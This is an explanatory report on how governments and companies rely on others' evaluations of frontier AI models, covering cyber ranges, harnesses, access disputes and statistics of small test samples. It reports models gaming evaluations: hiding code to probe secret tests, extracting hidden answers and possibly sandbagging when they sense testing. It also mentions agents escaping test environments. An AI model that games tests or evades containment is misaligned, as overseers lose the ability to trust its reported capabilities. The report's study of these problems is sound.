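# Trusting shared evaluations of frontier AI models when only some parties can run the tests

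## What does it mean to rely on someone else's evaluation of a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer has prevented it from doing. Developers consult evaluations when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and governments increasingly consult them before issuing warnings or writing rules. Most people who act on a result had no part in producing it, and few could repeat the test, which requires access to the model, specialist staff, a lot of computing power and test material that testers often keep secret. A government, company or other body in this position is a relying party, which must decide how far to believe someone else's result.

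Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models first. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI) is a directorate of the British science and technology department, with over 100 technical staff and what AISI calls priority access to top models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two bodies' joint test of a Chinese model. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Government bodies like these meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to develop good testing practice. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Irregular, are organisations that no developer controls.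 They usually need a developer's permission to do their most useful work, and who gets that permission is disputed.

### How testers get a score

The simplest evaluation is a long list of questions with known answers. To learn whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, testers want a more realistic test, so they often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. AISI describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and weaknesses that experts arrange into a chain, so that each successful step makes the next one possible. The model receives a goal, such as finding protected data, and works towards it alone.

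A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. It can't run commands or keep a record of its earlier work. The harness is the software around the model that passes on instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, keeps a memory and records what happened. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. They may improve the instructions, add tools, allow more attempts or raise the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changes the measured capability of AI agents, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. So a model that breaks into a network in a test can do so under those conditions, but a failure shows only that this tester, with this harness and token limit, did not get it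 to break in.

Testers also often receive a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The public version may refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs may block them. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what was asked, and an attacker who gets past the safeguards or steals the model won't be refused. AISI says it tests under conditions that reflect what a capable human attacker could do. TechInformed reports that in the Kimi K3 comparison, the two agencies tested closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions keep them on. Only the developer can provide such a version of a closed model, so even a well-funded government tester has to trust the developer to some extent.

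### From score to safety claim

A safety claim is a statement about a model's risk that rests on evaluation results, such as a statement that the model does not reach some threshold of danger. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, every Forum member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The firms set a capability level beyond which a model may need more testing or stronger safeguards, then judge from the evidence whether a model has reached it.

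OpenAI, for example, rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Neither criterion includes a score, so somebody has to decide how many solved tasks, and of what kind, amount to a novel attack on a hardened target, and two careful people could decide differently. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that preliminary test results for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. That conclusion depended partly on the model's results and partly on a decision about whether to require proof that the model was Critical or proof that it was not.

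A relying party that accepts a safety claim takes five things on trust:

1. The model in the test is the model in use. Developers revise models under one name. AISI has published results for a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than the one in its earlier work, and the newer one completed a cyber range that no model had completed before.
2. The test measures the stated risk. Answering exam questions about viruses is some distance from making one.
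3. The tester ran the test as described, with the stated harness, budget and rules, and without a fault that nobody noticed.
4. The report is complete, failed runs and awkward findings included.
5. The conclusion follows from the results. People can hang a sweeping claim on a sound test of one narrow skill.

A safety claim is only as good as the weakest of these.

An evaluation can fail through incompetence or through intent. A tester with a clumsy harness can publish the same low score as one who would rather not find anything. Seeing the method in detail, or having a second laboratory repeat the test, helps with doubts about competence. Those remedies do less against a bad motive, because somebody who wants a particular answer can choose the test, the checkpoint or the runs to publish, and then do everything else impeccably. To judge motive, a relying party wants to know who paid, who picked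 the model and who could have stopped publication. A government may think a rival's institute technically superb and still not believe it, or trust an ally's good faith but doubt that the ally's small team knows how to get the best out of a model.

### A worked case: Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the British institute's hardest cyber range. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its advice to British organisations included treating any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Other governments could read the same AISI publication but had no part in the test.

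Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and protective software on the machines. The model began on a computer running Kali Linux, an attack-oriented operating system, with network access but no credentials for the company's domains. It had to recover the password hash of the research domain's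 built-in administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password, and an attacker can reuse this one to take control of the domain. AISI gave the model that objective but no hints or internet access. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no planted route to the goal.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
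| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. For comparison, earlier in the year GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones, an easier AISI range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved it in 6 of 10.

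Strictly speaking, the model AISI tested was different from the model in use. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and both Astra models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* includes OpenAI's response that the released model has stricter safeguards and that wider access requires extra security vetting. The difference matters a good deal to a ministry that wants to know what an ordinary subscriber could do, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model out of its refusals. For a ministry worried about theft of the model, the version without safeguards is the relevant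 one. A government without special access could buy a subscription and check how often the public model refuses, but it could not confirm that the model AISI received was, safeguards aside, the one OpenAI went on to sell.

Outsiders can much more easily judge whether the range measures the risk of a real attack, because their own network engineers can review the design without access to a model. AISI raised most of the objections itself. The network had no security team, and neither humans nor AI responded to incidents. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The software patches dated from before September 2026, and the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. It also lacked the accumulated old systems that make many real networks easier to attack, so not every difference made the range easier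 to attack than a real network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He did think it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

A mistake in a router's configuration meant that the test did not run quite as AISI intended. The models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They skipped that stage, though they still had no passwords. Diario TI adds that AISI's own review had missed the mistake. Other governments know about it because AISI disclosed it, but they cannot establish that there was no second one without access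 to the range, or at least to the full records of the runs. Those records also matter because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The error also complicates one of AISI's conclusions. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post. There is a decent argument for this on the task the models actually faced, since a better harness or a larger budget could have improved the results. But AISI meant the task to start outside the network, and the success rate may be too high for that task. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

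A relying party has only the tester's word that the evaluation reports every run. If the runs were independent and alike, 12 successes in 12 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 78% (the value of *p* for which *p*¹² = 0.05), which is still alarming. But this calculation assumes that there were only 12 runs. If a tester had made 15 and left out three failures, the relying party would see the same 12 out of 12. Nothing suggests that AISI did this, and its account of the interrupted run counts slightly in its favour.

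Relying parties who learn of a result from the press lose more information. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes its headline from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, though the article also gives the median. The Jakarta Post reports only the five-hour figure, which is about a third of the typical time. Mathur's article uses the phrase "small, weakly defended company network" for Zero Energy, but AISI had used it to describe The Last Ones.

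OpenAI already rates both Astra models Critical. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian outlet cursdeguvernare.ro, presents the models' behaviour in the range as support for that rating. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The novelty and the bare objective fit OpenAI's definition of Critical well. The result fits "hardened" and "from start to finish" less well, because Credential Guard was off and the router let the models in past the outer machines. Anyone with the two documents can debate whether the result meets the definition, without access to the models.

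There is some evidence, though modest, for doubting AISI's competence, because it built a range with a flaw and did not notice in time. The evidence for doubting its motives is only circumstantial. AISI had shared the findings with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he warned on 30 November of a "tipping point" in AI. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he was calling for an international agreement under which independent experts could check developers, and was also opening AISI's expertise to other countries. A suspicious foreign ministry could say that the result suited the host. Against that suspicion, AISI published a fault that weakens its own headline result. It also says it had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, though only AISI reports that expectation.

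A government without access can best check an evaluation by looking for another tester's measurements. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a jump over GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on its multi-step attack scenarios, and from 14% to 63% on the easy problems in a set that involves finding flaws in real systems. Neither model solved a problem in the hardest category. These results are good evidence for AISI's finding that Astra is much stronger than its predecessor, but weaker evidence for claims about well-defended targets. They also don't help confirm which model was tested, since both testers depended on OpenAI to supply it. A more direct check may become possible during 2027, when the NCSC expects open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to reach comparable cyber capabilities. A government with enough computing power and its own cyber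 range could then test one without asking permission, though the warning would be less useful by then.

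## Who can test frontier models, and who has to take others' word?

A government that doesn't want to wait for an open-weight equivalent has to test the closed model itself. This takes evaluation capacity, which means access to the model, people who know how to test it, computing power, test material that wasn't in the model's training data, and legal authority to require a test. A body that lacks any of these has to rely partly on others. AISI is probably the best-equipped public tester in the world, but it can't make developers hand anything over.

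### What a tester needs

Three public bodies are in the best position to test American models: Britain's AISI, America's CAISI and the EU's AI Office. The British figures below come from AISI itself. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urges members of Congress to fund NIST, puts CAISI's allocation for the previous year at $10 million, while the think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. The AI Office's headcount comes from a press article, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

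| Body | Resources | Access before release | Legal power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66m a year, over 100 technical staff | By voluntary agreement | None |
| CAISI | $10m or $15m a year | By voluntary agreement, ahead of other governments | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff of all kinds | None as of right | Yes, for models on the EU market |

Even on IFP's figure, AISI has more than five times CAISI's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million in the summer of 2026, but FedScoop reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the agency would need. The budget understates what the Americans can do, though. CAISI develops its tests with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, which know things about weapons that a civilian institute can't look up. (The agency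 now has a new name, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but most writing about it still uses the old one.)

Staffing is harder to compare because the AI Office's 125 people include those who write guidance and enforce the law. The Decoder reports that the office had trouble hiring in late 2025. Key posts were vacant, rigid pay scales put off people from industry, and candidates took other jobs during the months of paperwork. AISI, by contrast, can pay above the usual civil service rates.

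The computing power for a test can be cheap. The 23 successful runs of Zero Energy would have cost less than $7,000 in total if each had cost the median, and almost any ministry could afford that. But that figure covers only two models, both of which succeeded. When a model fails, the tester has to decide how much more to spend before believing the failure. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of British public computing, so it can afford to keep testing.

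Building test material takes more resources than running the tests, mostly people's time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Once the best models solve a range every time, AISI can't use it to compare the next ones and has to start building again. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes use it. Inspect saves newcomers a good deal of programming, but they still need secret questions and a network to attack.

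Anyone with a subscription can test the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, once it is released. AISI has agreements that give it access to models before release, and CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as partners. Early testing can lead to changes in the released model. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. AISI's parent department, DSIT (2026), says in its annual report that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

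The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't publish a full list of the models it tests. In January a parliamentary question asked whether AISI had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the answer from Kanishka Narayan, now AI minister, that the government gives no running commentary on the models under test. There may be good reasons for this, but when AISI publishes nothing about a model, other governments can't tell whether it found nothing alarming, found something and kept quiet, or never had the model.

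### The access disputes of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from general sale because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The company gave the preview to 12 large American technology firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to 40 other organisations. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

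Politico then asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe what they knew. According to The Decoder, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Apple, however, had a preview of the model, a potential hacking tool. Brussels opened its own negotiations with Anthropic, which continued through the spring and summer.

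An American executive order on 2 June set up a government preview of certain new models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the preview is officially voluntary and that the threshold for a "covered" model is classified. On 12 June, the government restricted two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and cut off foreign users, three days after Fable 5 was released. Officials cited technologies essential to national security, and they disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. They lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

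There is only weak evidence that American testers had found a problem, though other governments might infer it from a restriction like this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline and had only a minor part in the decision, which resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and business leaders. AISI had access to both models before release, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

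When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, AISI had not had access to it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times's report that comparable American organisations did get access, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

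Nine days later, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners had received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

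On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that both companies had launched new models two days before the story appeared. AISI ran its November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. When testing windows are that short, a tester who has to wait two weeks for someone else to finish may well miss the launch.

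The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story without confirmation from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models" and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The November tests of a pre-release OpenAI model are better evidence that the reversal was real, at least for OpenAI. AISI also plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy.

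Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption was probably longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it. The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that Narayan gave no guarantee when asked how long the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

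### The reasons each side gives

The American case for going first is about security. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software shows whoever has it how to break into other people's computers. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a reasonable argument for a head start but a poor one for making an ally wait until after the launch, since British hospitals and banks need to patch their software too. The same official also gave a simpler reason, that "they're American companies", which is more about ownership than safety.

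Each additional tester also raises the risk of a leak, because it adds accounts and people through whom a model without safeguards could get out. The usual remedy is to let testers query the model on the developer's own machines, so that its parameters stay there, though a stolen login would still be dangerous. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, maps these risks but still recommends that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical work. When the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, listed 2026's incidents of agents escaping control in tests, she named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, so the year's record doesn't single out foreign governments as the weak point.

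The Decoder attributes Europe's exclusion in April to a lack of technical competence. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice and was willing to talk, but the EU had no counterpart that could work at AISI's technical level. This explanation is plausible for April but does not fit September well, when AISI went without Mythos 5.1 even though it had not become less capable over the summer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, which would mean that a more capable tester lost its place to a less capable one.

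Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute offers an explanation that better fits what happened in September. He argues that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset, and that it can see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. TNW quotes him as saying that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". CAISI's official mission gives his argument some support, because it includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an awkward duty for an agency whose test results foreign governments would like to rely on.

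In a University of Surrey white paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski say that governments need to consider sovereign control of powerful AI systems, though they concede that Britain has almost no chance of competing head-to-head with America and China. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". Britain would need new legislation to do that, while the EU already has such legislation.

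### What the EU's legal powers add

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of the riskiest models must evaluate them (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't release its developer from these duties.

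Article 92 of the Act goes further and lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. It can do so if a developer's answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk to the whole Union. It may request access through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while AISI has no comparable power.

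The Commission has so far used its new powers mainly to ask questions. In late August it wrote to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety measures, including how they used outside experts to test their models. Virkkunen says the Act requires such outside testing for very capable models. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as admitting that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

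ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the new powers took effect. The powers may have helped, but the talks had begun about four months before they came into force, and ENISA is a separate agency from the AI Office.

The Act is weakest before release, when AISI does its most useful work. Its obligations apply to models on the EU market, and Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines in April because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on the market. The obligations also cover some internal uses that affect people in the EU. Whether the Act covers accidents during testing is also disputed. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before release, and that legal specialists therefore doubt it applies to the agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July. A Commission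 official thinks the exemption ends once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. If the Commission acts on that reading, the companies may well take it to court.

An American order could also defeat a European demand. The Commission has leverage over Anthropic because Anthropic wants to sell in Europe. If the US government forbids a company to supply a model abroad, as it briefly did in June, the company is very unlikely to break American law to satisfy Article 92. With the model off the European market, the Commission may also have no breach to fine.

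Even if none of this got in the way and the Commission demanded and received access to GPT-6.2 Astra tomorrow, it would still need more to repeat AISI's test. It would need a hardened network for the model to attack, a harness, people who can tell a real failure from a badly set token limit, and a version of the model with its safeguards off. The network alone took AISI five months. The AI Office can hire experts, and it has a scientific panel of 60 to advise it, but hiring and building both take time, and developers replace their best models every few months. The Commission can use its legal right under Article 92 to overcome a developer's refusal, but that doesn't shorten the rest of the work, and a badly run test under Article 92 would be no more believable than a badly run voluntary one.

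### Countries and companies further back in the queue

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI-like organisations in ten other countries. Japan set up its institute in 2024 inside an existing agency for information technology, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Both countries have the engineers to run good tests on models already public, and they can write tests in languages and settings that American testers neglect. Neither can compel an American developer to do anything before a launch, and Japan's AI law of 2025 carries no fines. In April, both had to rely on public information about Mythos Preview.

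China has plenty of skilled staff and strong AI developers. Since 2023 it has also required companies to complete a security assessment before launching certain AI services to the public. But it lacks access to the best American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer in China. American evaluators can get Chinese models much more easily because several of the leading ones are open-weight, and CAISI has tested some of them without Chinese permission.

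Smaller developers are relying parties too, though they get less attention than governments. A start-up knows its own model well, but if it builds a product on another company's model, it sees only what any customer sees. In April, being one of the partners Anthropic chose was a better route to access than being a government. In Europe, a small firm that trains a very capable model of its own would have a different problem, because it would have to find and pay outside experts to test the model.

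Developing economies have the fewest resources and the least leverage to test frontier models. Kenya was the only African founding member of the International Network in 2024, and it joined without a testing institute on the scale of AISI. Membership lets its officials take part in discussions of method but gives them no right to access unreleased models. Legislation would help Kenya less than it helps the EU, because a developer that refuses the Commission risks losing one of the richest markets in the world, whereas a company could leave a small market out of a launch and lose little.

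Staff and time are probably bigger obstacles than the price of tokens. A ministry in Nairobi could afford a few dozen runs at a few hundred dollars each. It would find it much harder to keep a team that can build a cyber range, when AI companies will pay its members many times a government salary, and to spend months on a test that may be out of date when it's ready.

Borrowed results are also less useful to such a ministry because testers choose targets that reflect their own countries' concerns. AISI sensibly left old, neglected machines out of Zero Energy because it wanted to find the upper limit of what the models could do. But a government that runs its tax system on old, unpatched servers needs to know how cheaply a much weaker model could break in, which AISI's twelve successes out of twelve don't show.

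## Why can a reported score mislead a party that cannot repeat the test?

A party that cannot repeat the test usually gets a score, a short description of the method and perhaps a chart. The score can mislead even when everyone is honest, because the tester had to choose a harness, a budget, a scoring rule and a number of runs. Another competent tester could have chosen differently and published a very different score. The score can also mislead because the tester, or the company that supplied the model, wanted a particular result.

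### How the harness moves a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with human players. The games don't test for danger, but they show unusually clearly how a harness affects a score, because the ARC Prize foundation, which is behind the games, ran one model on the same games in two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

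The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's model. The model can write notes, and it carries forward only the ones it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can continue using its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
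|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depends heavily on the reasoning setting in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was the cheaper of the two record runs, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so a low score doesn't mean the tester spent too little.

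OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI recommends that testers use the same settings as its own products.

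OpenAI has an obvious interest in that recommendation, but it is broadly right for safety claims. An attacker will use whatever harness works best, so a low score from a plain harness is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Comparing two developers' models requires a common harness, which is why ARC Prize keeps the plain one. ARC Prize now publishes both figures with labels.

News reports can easily drop the label that says which harness produced a score. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web admits that it published this comparison too. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large rise over Sol, but readers could not learn that figure from the headline.

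A token limit can have the same effect in a test of dangerous capabilities. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of cyber tests in which each model gets only 2.5 million tokens per task, so that AISI can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 failed at least one attempt at one of the six longest tasks under that limit, but solved the same task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI says that scores under the limit understate what models can do, so readers know the scores are too low, but not by how much.

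### How a scoring rule moves it

Even when every question in a test is sound, which isn't always true, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. METR, an independent evaluator, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

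When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests grading its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
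|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible because the model didn't do the task it was given, but it may understate the model's skill, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's skill at software, though a criminal using the model wouldn't care how it got the answer. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

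The choice also affects the model's ranking. Transformer notes that with a horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That ranking would not hold if Sol's horizon were 270 hours.

METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement seems reasonable, but a government that accepts it as an independent finding is partly trusting OpenAI.

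AISI faces the same problem. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its staff read the records of runs by hand before publishing to check that cheating hasn't inflated a result, but they can only remove the cheating they recognise. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that a score can also be too low, because a model that can tell it is being tested may understate its harmful capabilities.

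### How little ten runs settle

In April AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model finished 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer checkpoint that AISI tested later finished 6 of 10. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the success rate doubled.

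An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval extends from the rate at which 3 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time to the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Successes on The Last Ones | Model | Exact 95% interval |
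|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 26% to 88% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint; GPT-5.5 | 7% to 65% |
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% to 31% |
| 0 of 5 at the full token budget | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% to 52% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap over most of their length. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the 9 successes in the 20 runs were split between them by chance, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would happen about 37% of the time. The usual threshold is less than 5%, so the runs don't show a difference.

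A model that fails all five attempts at a task could still have a success rate of about half. This should worry anyone who relies on such a result as evidence that the model can't do the task.

Many published error bars would hide this. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates. The usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, produced intervals that missed the true rate too often. When a model succeeds every time, the formula gives an interval of zero width, so AISI's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy would be reported as 100% with a margin of error of zero.

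Exact methods err in the other direction and are too cautious. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For 3 successes in 10 runs against 6 in 10, it gives about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better. This doesn't contradict the Fisher test. The runs make an improvement likely but don't prove it, and the improvement could be tiny or huge. A tester would need about 42 runs of each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

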